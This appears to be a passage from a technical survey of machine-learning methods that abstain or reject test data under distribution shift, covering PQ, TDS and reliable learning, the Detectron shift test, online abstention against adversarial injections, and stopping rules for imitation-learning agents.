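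If the designer has everything in both columns, min-max abstention's worst-case loss over the consistent rules is no higher than that of the density-ratio rule, up to the search error, because the density-ratio rule is one of the plans available to it. A designer with a large neural network may have neither a credible hypothesis class nor reliable input densities, and then neither guarantee applies.

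## Refusing a whole batch, and the computing cost of refusal

Rejectron and min-max abstention decide separately whether to refuse each input, and both rely on searches that can take impractically long even for linear classifiers. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) looked for faster algorithms in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* by requiring the learner to accept or refuse the test set as a whole.

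In their model, called TDS learning, the learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, as in PQ learning. It then either rejects the test set or accepts it and returns a classifier that answers every input. Two conditions must hold, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Soundness: if the learner accepts, the classifier's error on Q is at most ε.
- Completeness: if Q equals P, the learner accepts.

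Completeness stops the learner from rejecting everything, but it is a weak requirement because it allows the learner to reject whenever Q differs from P at all, even when an ordinary classifier would have done well.

### When to refuse the whole batch

Batch refusal suits a decision made once for a whole population, such as whether a hospital should install a classifier trained elsewhere. An accepted classifier has 100% coverage, so its joint error equals its selective risk, which is not true of a PQ learner that refuses many inputs.

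Batch refusal also works better when no rule in the class is perfect. Let λ be the lowest sum of training error and test error that any single rule achieves. With enough data and computing time, a TDS learner can keep its error to about 2λ, and no learner can improve on the order of λ. For PQ learning, the floor is of order √λ. Ignoring constants, when λ = 1% the floor is about 1% for TDS learning and about 10% for PQ learning. The TDS learner does better because it can reject a difficult Q outright, and the definition doesn't penalise this as long as Q differs from P.

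TDS learning suits mixed batches less well. In the mushroom example, nine tenths of the test photographs show familiar species, but a TDS learner must either reject the whole batch or label every photograph, including those of the new species. A spammer who adds a few strange images to a day's uploads might cause the learner to reject them all.

A designer can also use a PQ learner for batch decisions, rejecting the batch if the learner refuses too many test inputs and labelling every input otherwise. Goel, Shetty and colleagues bound the resulting error. Suppose the PQ learner has a joint error of 1% and a false refusal rate of 1%, and the designer wants to accept every Q within a total variation distance of 5% from P. If the designer allows another 1% for sampling error, an accepted classifier is wrong on at most 8% of inputs.

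### From batch refusal to individual refusals

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that the opposite conversion is also possible by constructing an efficient PQ learner from any efficient TDS learner that works for every P. This direction looks harder because rejecting a batch doesn't reveal which inputs caused the rejection.

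If the TDS learner accepts, its classifier can answer every test input. If it tends to reject, its decisions contain a little information about single inputs. Suppose it takes 1,000 test inputs and accepts 99% of the time when they come from P but only 39% of the time when they come from Q. If we start with a batch from P and replace its inputs in order with inputs from Q, the acceptance rate falls by 60 percentage points over 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.06 points or more. We can test a new input by putting it in that position, with inputs from Q before it and inputs from P after it. The learner is slightly more likely to accept if the new input came from P than if it came from Q, so this procedure is a weak distinguisher, a test for single inputs that is barely better than guessing.

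Boosting combines many weak tests into a strong one. AdaBoost, a standard boosting method, repeatedly reweights the inputs and looks for a new weak test. AdaBoost can get stuck here because the TDS learner may accept the reweighted inputs. The learner then returns a classifier that is accurate for the new weights, but perhaps not for Q, and gives no further help in telling P from Q.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues instead use the weak distinguishers to split the inputs into regions, and run the TDS learner again on the training and test inputs in each region. They stop splitting a region when one of three things happens:

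| What happens in the region | What the PQ learner does there | Why this is safe |
|---|---|---|
| The TDS learner accepts | Answers with the classifier it returns | That classifier is accurate on the region's test inputs |
| Nearly all the inputs come from Q | Refuses | The region contains very little of P |
| Nearly all the inputs come from P | Gives any label | The region contains very little of Q |

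With ε at 1%, for example, the learner can refuse a region that contains 20% of Q if it contains at most 0.2% of P. All the refused regions together then contain at most 1% of P.

The construction takes polynomial time but is far from practical. If the TDS learner needs 1,000 examples, a single input may pass through more than four million splits, ignoring constants, and each split runs the TDS learner again. The result matters more because it shows that if a class is too hard for PQ learning under arbitrary distributions, switching to batch refusal will not help.

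### Reliable learning and Slice-and-Dice

To find out which classes are too hard, theorists use a third problem, reliable agnostic learning, in which training and test inputs come from the same distribution but the labels can be arbitrary. *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* (Kanade and Thaler, 2014) defines a positive reliable learner by two limits. Its false positives make up at most ε of all inputs, and its false negatives make up at most ε more than those of the best rule in the class that makes no false positives. This suits an email filter that must almost never block a genuine message. If the best rule that blocks no genuine messages lets through spam amounting to 20% of all mail, then with ε at 1% the filter may let through spam amounting to 21% of all mail and block genuine messages amounting to 1%.

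In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade show that a reliable learner is enough for PQ learning. Rejectron needs a full empirical risk minimiser, which is generally harder to build. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples, and "slice" the inputs into those it labels negative and those it labels positive.
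2. In the negative slice, build an artificial dataset. Half of it comes from P with the true labels, which are nearly all negative. The other half comes from Q, and every input in it gets a positive label.
3. Run a positive reliable learner on this dataset, and refuse every input in the slice that the resulting rule labels positive.
4. Repeat step 3 on the test inputs that remain, until few are left or the new rule would refuse less than a share ε/2 of them.
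5. Do the same in the positive slice with the labels reversed.

The rules found in step 3 refuse little of P because they have almost no false positives. The true rule has none on the artificial data, since the training examples have their true labels and every test input counts as positive. When the reliable learner finds almost nothing more to refuse, few errors remain on test inputs in the negative slice. If many remained, the true rule would label all of those inputs positive, and the reliable learner, which has to do almost as well as the true rule, would find more to refuse.

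Kalai and Kanade use a four-point example to show why slicing is necessary. The class contains all straight boundaries through the origin, the training inputs are u and −u, and the test inputs are u, −u, v and −v. The learner should refuse v and −v because it can't know their labels. But any line through the origin puts v and −v on opposite sides, so no rule in the class can single out both. The negative slice contains only one point from each pair, and a line through the origin can separate those two points.

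A slice takes at most (2/ε) ln(1/ε) rounds. At ε = 1%, the limit is 921 rounds, each using a reliable learner accurate to about five parts in a million.

The reduction also works in reverse. A positive reliable learner can train a PQ learner on the negative examples, give it the positive examples as unlabelled test inputs, and then label positive whatever the PQ learner refuses or labels positive. PQ learning, TDS learning and reliable learning are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors, when the learner must handle every distribution.

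### Why simple rules become hard to learn

A conjunction requires several conditions at once, such as "fever and cough and no vaccination". Conjunctions are easy to learn without a shift, because the learner can start with every possible condition and delete each one that some positive example violates. A DNF formula is an OR of conjunctions, such as a rule that counts a patient as high-risk if they fit any one of ten profiles. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for learning DNF formulas under arbitrary distributions since Leslie Valiant raised the problem in 1984.

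An efficient way to learn conjunctions with refusal would provide one. Each of the ten profiles is a conjunction with no false positives, and at least one of them fits a tenth or more of the high-risk patients. A positive reliable learner for conjunctions must therefore find a rule that has almost no false positives and picks out nearly a tenth of the high-risk patients. Such a rule is only slightly better than guessing, but boosting can combine many of them into an accurate classifier.

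*On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025) lists three assumptions, any one of which would imply that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn DNF formulas under every distribution. One is that no polynomial-time algorithm can certify that typical random K-SAT formulas, which are long lists of logical constraints, have no solution. Such assumptions could turn out to be false. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, OpenAI and Anthropic each said that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a different assumption that hundreds of studies rely on. Disproving that hypothesis would not by itself make DNF formulas learnable in polynomial time.

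A similar obstacle applies to linear classifiers, or halfspaces. Linear programming can learn one efficiently when P and Q are the same. But Klivans, Patel and colleagues show that TDS learning of halfspaces with error ε is at least as hard as ordinary learning of an intersection of about 1/ε halfspaces. Such an intersection labels an input positive only if it lies on the positive side of every boundary. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for learning an intersection of even two halfspaces. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (2026) gives the first algorithm for two that runs faster than fully exponential time, but it still takes about 2 to the power √D steps for D measurements, with extra logarithmic factors in the exponent.

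Assuming that no input lies too close to the boundary, known as a margin assumption, does not help much. Conjunctions of yes-or-no measurements are linear classifiers with a moderate margin, so the DNF obstacle remains even under this assumption. All of these results describe how computing time grows with problem size, so they do not rule out a usable learner for a particular problem with ten measurements.

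Some classes, such as parity rules, remain easy. A parity rule labels an input by whether an odd number of certain bits are 1. If the learner knows the labels of 1100 and 0110, it can compute the label of their bitwise sum, 1010. It can therefore answer every input that it can build from training inputs in this way, and refuse the rest. Its answers are always right if the true rule is a parity. Among n + 1 inputs with D bits, at most D cannot be built from the others, so the average refusal rate on P is at most D/(n + 1), or 1% for 100 bits and 9,999 examples. Agnostic learning of parities, in contrast, appears to take nearly exponential time, and several cryptographic systems depend on the difficulty of learning parities from noisy labels.

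### Training data with a known shape

The hardness results concern learners that must work for every P. If P has a convenient shape, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan can avoid them without any assumption about Q. Their running times, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors in the exponents, include:

| Class | Training distribution | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces with a boundary through the centre | Gaussian, among others | Polynomial in D and 1/ε |
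| All halfspaces, if one is always right | Gaussian | D to the power log(1/ε) |
| Decision trees with s nodes | Uniformly random bits | D to the power log(s/ε) |
| Intersections of ℓ halfspaces | Gaussian or uniformly random bits | D to the power ℓ⁶/ε² |

The method in the last row is efficient only in that the exponent does not depend on D. At ε = 1%, the exponent is at least 10,000.

Most of these algorithms compare moments, which are averages of products of measurements, such as means, variances and correlations. The learner rejects the test set if its moments up to some degree differ noticeably from those of P. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training labels and predicts labels from its sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that are close on P are also close on Q.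 To extend this to the true rule, the proof requires one polynomial that is never below the rule and another that is never above it, with a small average squared gap between them on P.

The number of moments grows quickly. For 100 measurements, there are about 4.6 million of them up to degree four.

Even when the learner knows P completely, TDS learning can take much longer than ordinary learning. A rule on bits is monotone if changing a 0 to a 1 never turns a positive label negative. On uniformly random bits, ordinary learning of monotone rules takes time of about 2 to the power √D for a fixed error, but Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that every TDS learner for these rules needs time exponential in D.

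*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) gives a polynomial-time TDS learner for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth S-shaped activation function. The training inputs must be bounded, and polynomials of those inputs must rarely take extreme values. The result does not cover the deep networks in common use.

### Tolerating small shifts

Tests that compare moments can reject a batch because of a single input. Suppose a measurement has mean 0 and variance 1 in training, and one of 10,000 otherwise ordinary test inputs has a value of 100. That input raises the average square by 100²/10,000 = 1, from about 1 to about 2. The learner would reject the batch, although only 0.01% of it is unusual.

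Goel, Shetty and colleagues therefore define tolerant TDS learning, in which the learner must accept every Q within some distance θ of P. Their algorithm removes outliers instead of requiring the moments to match. It looks for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the test inputs than on P. If it finds one, the square must exceed some threshold far more often on the test inputs than it would under P. The algorithm discards the test inputs where the square exceeds that threshold and searches again.

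The error of an accepted classifier is then at most a constant times λ, plus 2θ + ε. If some rule is always right, λ is zero, so with θ at 5% and ε at 1% the bound is 11%. Some error is unavoidable, because a learner that has to accept a batch with 5% unfamiliar inputs also has to label them.

The same procedure gave the first PQ learner for halfspaces on Gaussian data whose running time is not exponential in any power of D. Its running time is D to the power log(1/ε), up to a constant factor in the exponent, like that of the TDS learner in the table. The results hold only for a few training distributions, such as the Gaussian and uniformly random bits, and raw medical images follow neither of these.

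### Asking for labels of chosen inputs

Another way to avoid the hardness results is to let the learner choose inputs and ask for their labels before it sees the test set. Klivans, Patel and colleagues prove that such a learner can PQ learn halfspaces in polynomial time for any P and Q.

Suppose the boundary passes through the origin. The learner generates random inputs evenly in all directions, asks for their labels, flips the sign of each input labelled negative, and averages all the inputs. By symmetry, the average is perpendicular to the true boundary, apart from sampling error. The learner can then safely label every input that is far enough from its estimated boundary.

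If most training inputs lie close to the boundary, the learner applies a Forster transform, which stretches the space so that a reasonable share of them are farther from the boundary. It labels those, then transforms the rest and repeats until at most a share ε/2 of the training inputs remains unlabeled. New inputs go through the same steps, and the learner refuses any it can't label at any step. With high probability, all its answers are right, as Rivest and Sloan required, and it needs no batch of test inputs.

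The learner needs very many labels. For ten measurements, with ε at 1% and δ at 5%, the paper's constants give about 10 million queries per round, and there may be 212 rounds. Those constants are probably far from the best possible. A harder problem is that a radiologist can't label a random combination of pixel values, so the method suits cases where a simulation or a laboratory can supply the answer.

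### A practical test for harmful shift

Ginsberg and colleagues built their test, the Detectron, for ordinary neural networks and decision-tree models, without requiring a particular P. It trains rivals to disagree with the deployed classifier on the test batch and on fresh data from P, then compares the results. It trains up to five rivals for each batch and sets the alarm level so that only 5% of 100 fresh samples from P would trigger it. One version counts disagreements, and the other compares how evenly the classifier and its rivals, combined, spread their probability over the possible labels.

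The researchers tested the Detectron on three real shifts. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set for the CIFAR-10 image classes, with images collected in a subtly different way. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue from several hospitals, and the classifier's task is to detect cancer that has spread. The third dataset consists of heart disease records from several countries. The table compares the Detectron's second version with the best of seven competing methods at each sample size.

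| Dataset | Test inputs | Shifts detected by the Detectron | Shifts detected by the best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 35% | 33% |
| | 20 | 56% | 52% |
| | 50 | 92% | 74% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 97% | 42% |
| | 20 | 100% | 62% |
| | 50 | 100% | 89% |
| Heart disease | 10 | 45% | 15% |
| | 20 | 88% | 51% |
| | 50 | 100% | 98% |

Each figure comes from 100 random test sets, so differences of a few percentage points could be chance. The advantage with 10 or 20 inputs on Camelyon17 and the heart disease data is much too large to be chance, and it is useful for a clinic that wants to notice a problem after its first few patients.

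The Detectron limits false alarms but lacks the soundness guarantee of a TDS learner, so the classifier may be inaccurate even when the Detectron raises no alarm. With ten CIFAR-10.1 images, it missed the shift about two times in three. It can also miss harmful shifts when the model class is too simple. A clinic that ran it every day on an unchanged patient population would still get a false alarm about once every 20 days.

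The rivals may also help decide which inputs to refuse. On CIFAR-10.1, the classifier was more accurate on the images where all the rivals agreed with it, and its accuracy there rose as the researchers added rivals. Training the rivals takes the most computation. The 100 calibration samples can require up to 500 rivals, although the designer can train these before deployment because they use only data from P.

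A rejected population may go without the system. Ginsberg and colleagues describe a classifier that the test clears for two new hospitals but not for a third, whose patients may then receive worse care. When they trained a model on photographs of light-skinned celebrities, the test quickly raised an alarm on photographs of people with darker skin.

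## Refusing one input at a time in a stream

The learners in the last three sections see a batch of test inputs before they decide what to refuse. A content filter that has to act on each upload as it arrives can't wait for a batch. But it may learn the correct label soon after each decision, for example from a moderator, and can use that label on later inputs. An attacker then can't keep causing errors by resubmitting one misclassified image, because the filter can give every later copy the correct label.

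### When an adversary picks every input

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, study a learner that must never be wrong even though an adversary picks every input. The learner sees the correct label whenever it refuses, and is scored by how many times it refuses. They had in mind agents that learn by exploring, whose inputs depend on their earlier choices and so can't be treated as random draws.

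For a finite class, their learner follows the consistent selective strategy and refuses whenever two of the remaining rules disagree. Each refusal eliminates at least one rule, so a class of N rules leads to at most N − 1 refusals, however long the sequence. In one of their examples, one of a bar's regulars starts a fight whenever present, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner doesn't know who either person is and wants to predict which groups will fight. With 20 regulars, there are 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the owner refuses to predict at most 379 times. Memorising the outcome for each group separately could take about a million refusals.

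This limit can still be far higher than the number of mistakes an ordinary learner would make. In the earlier example where each rule labels a different input positive, 1,024 rules can lead to 1,023 refusals, but a learner that always guesses "negative" makes only one mistake.

For any class of 1,024 rules, a learner that always answers with the majority of the remaining rules makes at most ten mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. Judged by these worst cases, refusing often enough to avoid every mistake is worthwhile only if a mistake is more than 100 times as bad as a refusal.

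### What a few mistakes can save

*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum) lets the learner make up to k mistakes. Suppose k is 1 and there are 1,024 rules. The learner counts how many of the remaining rules give each label. If fewer than 32 give the minority label, it answers with the majority label. Otherwise it refuses. Each refusal before the first mistake eliminates at least 32 rules, so there are at most 32 such refusals. The mistake leaves fewer than 32 rules, so at most 30 refusals follow. Allowing one mistake cuts the worst case from 1,023 refusals to about 60.

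They note that this is essentially the well-known puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Someone with one egg has to try every floor from the bottom up. With a second egg, they can start with large jumps and go floor by floor only after the first egg breaks.

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, find the best possible trade-off for any class, at least for learners that don't randomise. For N cut-offs on a line, the worst-case total of mistakes and refusals is the largest t for which

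C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ N

where C(t, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from t. No other class of N rules has a higher total. For 1,024 cut-offs, the formula gives:

| Mistakes allowed | Most mistakes and refusals in total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 |
| 5 or more | 10 |

If each refusal incurs a loss of c = 0.2, the best choice is to allow three mistakes. The total loss is then at most 3 + 9 × 0.2 = 4.8, compared with 10 for majority voting and about 205 for a learner that is never wrong.

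Counting rules takes too long for rich classes, but Sayedi and colleagues give a fast method for rules of the form "positive if any of these symptoms is present". The learner keeps a list of symptoms it is unsure about. If a patient has exactly one of these and no symptom already known to count, the learner refuses, and the label then shows whether that symptom counts. If the patient has two or more, the learner answers "positive", and if that is wrong, none of them count. With 100 possible symptoms, the learner makes at most 50 mistakes, and if it makes M mistakes, it refuses at most 100 − 2M times. A learner that always answers can be forced into 100 mistakes.

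For infinite classes, a learner may be unable to avoid even one mistake by accepting a finite number of refusals. Suppose at most three of infinitely many inputs are positive. A learner that calls every new input negative makes at most three mistakes and never refuses. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that if the learner may make only two mistakes, an adversary can force any number of refusals. For cut-offs on a continuous line, an adversary can do this under any finite limit on mistakes, because it can always pick an input in the middle of the gap where the cut-off could still lie.

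### Ordinary inputs with adversarial ones mixed in

Most streams are not adversarial throughout. A filter's uploads, for example, come mainly from ordinary users, with an unknown number from spammers. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) model such streams in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. The adversary first picks a distribution P of ordinary, or "clean", inputs and a true labelling rule from the class. In each round, it decides whether to inject an input of its choice or have one drawn from P, without seeing the draw first. The learner answers or refuses, then sees the correct label, but is never told which inputs were injected.

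Every mistake counts, but refusals count only on clean inputs. This makes the model a sequential counterpart of PQ learning. If refusals on injected inputs counted too, the adversary could inject a point from the middle of the gap in every round, and each time the learner would have to make a refusal that counts or risk a mistake.

*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a processor that guesses which way a program will branch and starts work before the branch is decided. A right guess saves time and a wrong one wastes it. If the processor waits instead, an ordinary program loses the speed-up, but an attacker's program runs no slower than it would without guessing.

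The never-wrong learner makes few false refusals on cut-offs in this model. Injected inputs have correct labels, so they can only narrow the gap. The chance that the i-th clean input falls in the gap is still at most 2/i, so the learner makes fewer than 30 expected false refusals in a million rounds.

For intervals, the same learner may refuse nearly everything if positive inputs are rare. It can avoid this by risking one mistake. It answers "negative" until the first positive input appears, then refuses only in the gaps on either side of the known positive inputs. At most four of the first i clean inputs would fall in those gaps if they came last, so the expected number of false refusals in a million rounds is below 60.

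### Why a mistake must teach the learner something

To extend this idea to other classes, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues measure how much the learner still doesn't know with the shattering probability ρₖ. A set of rules shatters k inputs if its rules can label them in every possible way, and ρₖ is the chance that the current version space shatters k fresh inputs from P. For k = 1, it is the chance that a clean input falls in the disagreement region.

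Suppose P is uniform on a line from 0 to 1, the rules are intervals, and the learner has seen 99 evenly spaced negative inputs, which divide the line into 100 equal gaps. Any fresh input could still be positive, so ρ₁ is 100%. But two fresh inputs could both be positive only if they fall in the same gap, so ρ₂ is 1%.

Suppose an input arrives in the middle of a gap. If its label is negative, ρ₂ hardly changes. If its label is positive, the true interval must lie inside that gap and contain the input, and ρ₂ falls to 0.005%. The learner answers "negative". If that is a mistake, the learner still finds out roughly where the interval is.

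The general algorithm computes what ρₖ would become under each label. If both labels would leave ρₖ at 60% or more of its current value, the algorithm refuses. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave ρₖ larger. If that prediction is wrong, the other label was right, so ρₖ falls below 60% of its previous value. This can happen only a limited number of times before ρₖ becomes negligible. The algorithm starts with k = d, the VC dimension, and moves to a smaller k each time ρₖ becomes negligible.

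Few clean inputs cause a refusal. The algorithm refuses only if both labels would leave ρₖ large, which requires many sets of k fresh inputs to be shattered whichever label the current input has. Adding the current input to any such set gives a shattered set of k + 1 inputs. The algorithm has already made shattered sets of size k + 1 very rare before it works with sets of size k.

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues state limits of d² log T expected mistakes and 6d expected false refusals over T rounds. For d = 4 and a million rounds, these limits are 221 mistakes and 24 false refusals, although adding up the sizes in their proof gives about 249 mistakes. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, reworks parts of their proofs to correct inaccuracies.

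### The best rates when the learner knows P

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues conjectured that the number of mistakes should grow with d and not d². Blanchard and colleagues proved this in November 2026. Instead of working through one size at a time, their learner combines all the shattering probabilities in a weighted sum:

1 + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + β^d ρ_d

It refuses if both labels would leave this sum above three quarters of its current value, and otherwise gives the label that would leave it larger. Each mistake therefore cuts the sum by at least a quarter. The sum starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, because the true rule always remains in the version space. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

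d ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

The chance of refusing a clean input is at most 2/β in each round. For d = 4 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, setting β = T gives at most 192 mistakes and at most two expected false refusals. Setting β = 10,000 lowers the limit on mistakes to 128 but raises the limit on expected false refusals to 200.

The limit on mistakes holds in every run, but it bounds joint error, not selective risk. If only 1,000 of the million inputs were clean and the learner refused nearly all the others, 192 mistakes could be about a sixth of its answers.

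A bigger practical problem is that the learner has to know P exactly. Edelman and Goel (2026) point out in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that the obvious way to estimate the required probabilities from clean samples would take T^d samples, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

A rule that is nearly right on P can be wrong on every injected input. This is a problem for a simpler way of using P, which is to choose a finite list of rules that approximates the whole class on clean inputs and take a majority vote. There may be no rule on the list that fits the labels the learner sees, and then the limit on the number of mistakes no longer holds.

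### When the learner does not know P

Without P, the learner must work from a history containing an unknown number of injected inputs. It could estimate ρ₁ by removing each past input in turn and checking whether the rest determine its label. But an adversary can distort this estimate by injecting copies of one input. The other copies determine each copy's label, so the estimated share of uncertain inputs falls towards zero, even though the version space hasn't changed.

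Blanchard and colleagues use a weighted count instead of a share, so extra copies of an input can't dilute it. Their learner adds up weights for all the sets of past inputs that the class could still label in every possible way while matching the known labels of the other inputs. In the simplest version, each new input multiplies the sum by at most 1 + β, while each mistake cuts it by at least a quarter. This limits mistakes to a small share of all rounds if β is small.

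The limit on false refusals requires the adversary to fix its injections in advance, so that the clean inputs arrive in random order around them. Only about 2d/β of the clean inputs seen so far could cause a refusal if they came last, so the i-th clean input causes one with probability about 2d/(βi). Giving older inputs more weight removes a factor of log T from the total.

With β = √(d/T), mistakes and expected false refusals are both at most of order √(dT), which is 2,000 for d = 4 and a million rounds. This figure omits constant factors, which make a big difference. For the simplest version with β = 0.004, the paper's formulas give upper bounds of about 14,000 mistakes and 15,000 false refusals.

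The designer can lower one limit by raising the other, but their product stays around dT. Lowering the limit on mistakes to about 100 would raise the limit on false refusals to about 40,000, again ignoring constants.

### Why not knowing P is expensive

Edelman and Goel prove that the square root is unavoidable, even for a class with VC dimension 1. For a million rounds, their construction works as follows:

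1. Take a tree more than 1,000 levels deep in which every node has 1,000 children. Each rule labels the nodes on one path down from the root positive and all other nodes negative.
2. The adversary picks the true path at random and divides the sequence into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds.
3. In the first block, the inputs are random children of the root. In each later block, they are random children of the next node down the true path. Exactly one of the 1,000 children in each block is positive.
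4. The adversary picks one block at random to be the clean one, so P is the uniform distribution over that block's children. It injects the inputs in all the other blocks.

The class has VC dimension 1 because no rule can label a node positive and its ancestor negative, or label two nodes on separate branches both positive.

Suppose the learner sees a new child before the positive one has appeared. If it refuses, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this is the clean block and the refusal counts. If it answers, its best guess is "negative", which has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Earlier blocks don't help, because the path continues at random.

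The learner faces this choice about 430 times per block on average, so over 1,000 blocks any strategy has an expected total of at least about 430 mistakes and false refusals. A learner that knew P could identify the clean block and refuse freely in all the others. For d = 1, the bounds for known P limit it to 48 mistakes and two expected false refusals.

Blanchard and colleagues place several such trees side by side to show that the dependence on d is also unavoidable. Their lower bound matches their upper bound up to constants for every balance between mistakes and false refusals.

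The upper bounds improved quickly in 2026. The 2023 paper had covered only rectangles and classes with VC dimension 1. For the classes with VC dimension 1, its bounds were about 7,400 mistakes and 3,700 false refusals in a million rounds. In February 2026, Edelman and Goel added linear classifiers with two measurements, at a rate of order T^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors. The same month, *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* gave the first guarantee for every class with finite VC dimension, at a rate of order T^(3/4). But the bound also included factors of d² and log T, so for d = 4 and a million rounds, its limit on false refusals was far larger than the number of rounds. The November paper brought the rate down to √(dT).

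Edelman and Goel contrast their result for linear classifiers with earlier work on attackers who add correctly labelled training examples. Without refusal, such an attacker can add many examples aimed at one test input and make linear classifiers impossible to learn reliably, even with two measurements. In a stream, an attacker can still use many injections to spoil one clean input, but this adds only one error to the learner's total.

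### Adversaries that react

A learner that knows P has the same guarantee against an adaptive adversary, whose injections can depend on earlier clean inputs and the learner's decisions. If the learner doesn't know P, the argument about random order fails, because a different order of clean inputs would have led to different injections.

Blanchard and colleagues build on a method from *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*. The learner could estimate the shattering probabilities from clean past inputs, but it isn't told which ones are clean. It therefore runs a separate predictor for every possible choice of past inputs and combines their outputs, giving less weight to predictors that make mistakes. One of these predictors uses only clean inputs, and the combination does almost as well as that one.

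This method works for linear classifiers and other classes where a limited number of labels can produce only a limited variety of version spaces. With p measurements, its bounds on mistakes and false refusals both include a term of order p⁵ log⁵ T. Even for p = 2 and a million rounds, this term is about 16 million before constants, which is more than the number of rounds, so the guarantee is uninformative at this size. Whether a learner can achieve low error against adaptive adversaries for every class with finite VC dimension is still open.

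### When refusal hides the label

If a moderator reviews every image the filter refuses, the filter can learn from the moderator's decisions. If the filter blocks refused images instead, nobody may ever check them. A never-wrong learner then can't learn anything, because it sees labels only for the inputs it answers. The remaining rules already agree on those inputs, so those labels add no information.

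The learners that know P avoid this problem because their guarantees only require them to learn from mistakes. A learner has to answer to make a mistake, and it always sees the label when it answers.

When P is unknown, storing only the revealed labels would bias the history, because the learner's decisions determine which labels it sees. Blanchard and colleagues therefore keep all past inputs without labels and update the version space only after mistakes. They also reset it at regular intervals to limit its dependence on the order of the clean inputs. Against injections fixed in advance, this method achieves the same rate as before, plus a term of order d log³ T in the false refusals. For d = 4 and a million rounds, that term is about 12,000 before constants, several times the 2,000 from the main term. Hidden labels therefore don't change the rate for very long sequences but could matter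 a lot for shorter ones.

### Wrong and noisy labels

All the guarantees for injected inputs so far require every label to be correct. For fully adversarial sequences, Zhang and Chaudhuri let the labels differ from some rule in the class on up to l inputs. The learner must then be allowed at least l mistakes. Otherwise, even if the class contains only one rule, the adversary can use exceptions to push the learner to its mistake limit. After that, the learner must refuse every new input indefinitely, because each one might be another exception.

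When more mistakes are allowed, the number of refusals is again finite for a finite class. For 1,024 rules, two exceptions and four allowed mistakes, the paper's bound on total mistakes and refusals is about 137, compared with 11 when there are no exceptions.

Random noise slows learning because each label gives only partial evidence about the right prediction. Li and colleagues consider a learner that has to state a biased coin's chance of landing heads to within five percentage points. If it could observe that chance directly, it would need to refuse only once. If it sees only heads or tails, it needs about 740 refusals to reach 95% confidence, according to their formula.

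Heinzler extends the injection model to labels with random noise and proves limits on mistakes and false refusals for cut-offs. The learner has to decide when it has seen enough labels to eliminate a rule, whereas one label is enough without noise. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues had listed noisy labels and tasks with more than two labels among the open problems for their model.

Blanchard and colleagues' learner is also slow, because the sums it uses typically take time exponential in d to compute. They leave open whether a faster learner could achieve similar guarantees, perhaps by calling an empirical risk minimiser, as Rejectron does.

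## When a refusal stops an agent or calls for help

In the injection model, the learner's answers don't change the distribution of ordinary inputs. An agent's answers are actions, and each action helps determine the next input. If a self-driving car trained on human driving drifts out of its lane, its cameras show a view that careful drivers rarely see, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too. Some errors, such as crashes, can't be undone by good driving afterwards. Refusing is also harder for an agent. While a refused scan can wait in a queue, a car that refuses to steer at 60 miles an hour needs a fallback, such as pulling over or handing control to a person.

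### Learning when to stop

In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel and colleagues study an agent that imitates an expert and may stop partway through a task. The learner has recordings of the expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but recordings from the test environment show only the situations the expert met, not its actions. For driving, the training recordings might come from a fleet of cars with steering sensors, and the test recordings from dashcams in a new city. The same action may have completely different effects in the two environments, but the expert uses the same rule for choosing actions, called a policy, in both.

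The agent must meet two conditions for a small ε:

- In the training environment, it stops before the end of a run with probability at most ε.
- In the test environment, its expected cost before stopping is at most ε above what the expert's would be under the same stopping rule.

This problem extends PQ learning to sequences, with needless stops taking the place of false refusals. A designer could run Rejectron separately at each step, but a task with H steps has H chances for an error to be missed. The number of recordings needed then grows with H², so a 100-step task could need 10,000 times as many as a one-step task with the same maximum loss.

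Goel and colleagues' algorithm, SeqRejectron, avoids this penalty:

1. Find the policies that match every recorded action, and choose one of them to act.
2. Use the test recordings to choose a small set of the other matching policies as "validators".
3. Act as long as every validator would do the same, and stop at the first disagreement.

A few validators are enough. Suppose we draw 20 policies at random from the same distribution, treat one as the expert's and use the other 19 as validators. By symmetry, the chance that the expert's policy disagrees with the acting policy before any validator does is at most 1 in 20, however long the recording is. A game-theoretic argument then shows that some way of choosing validators at random works about as well no matter which matching policy is the expert's.

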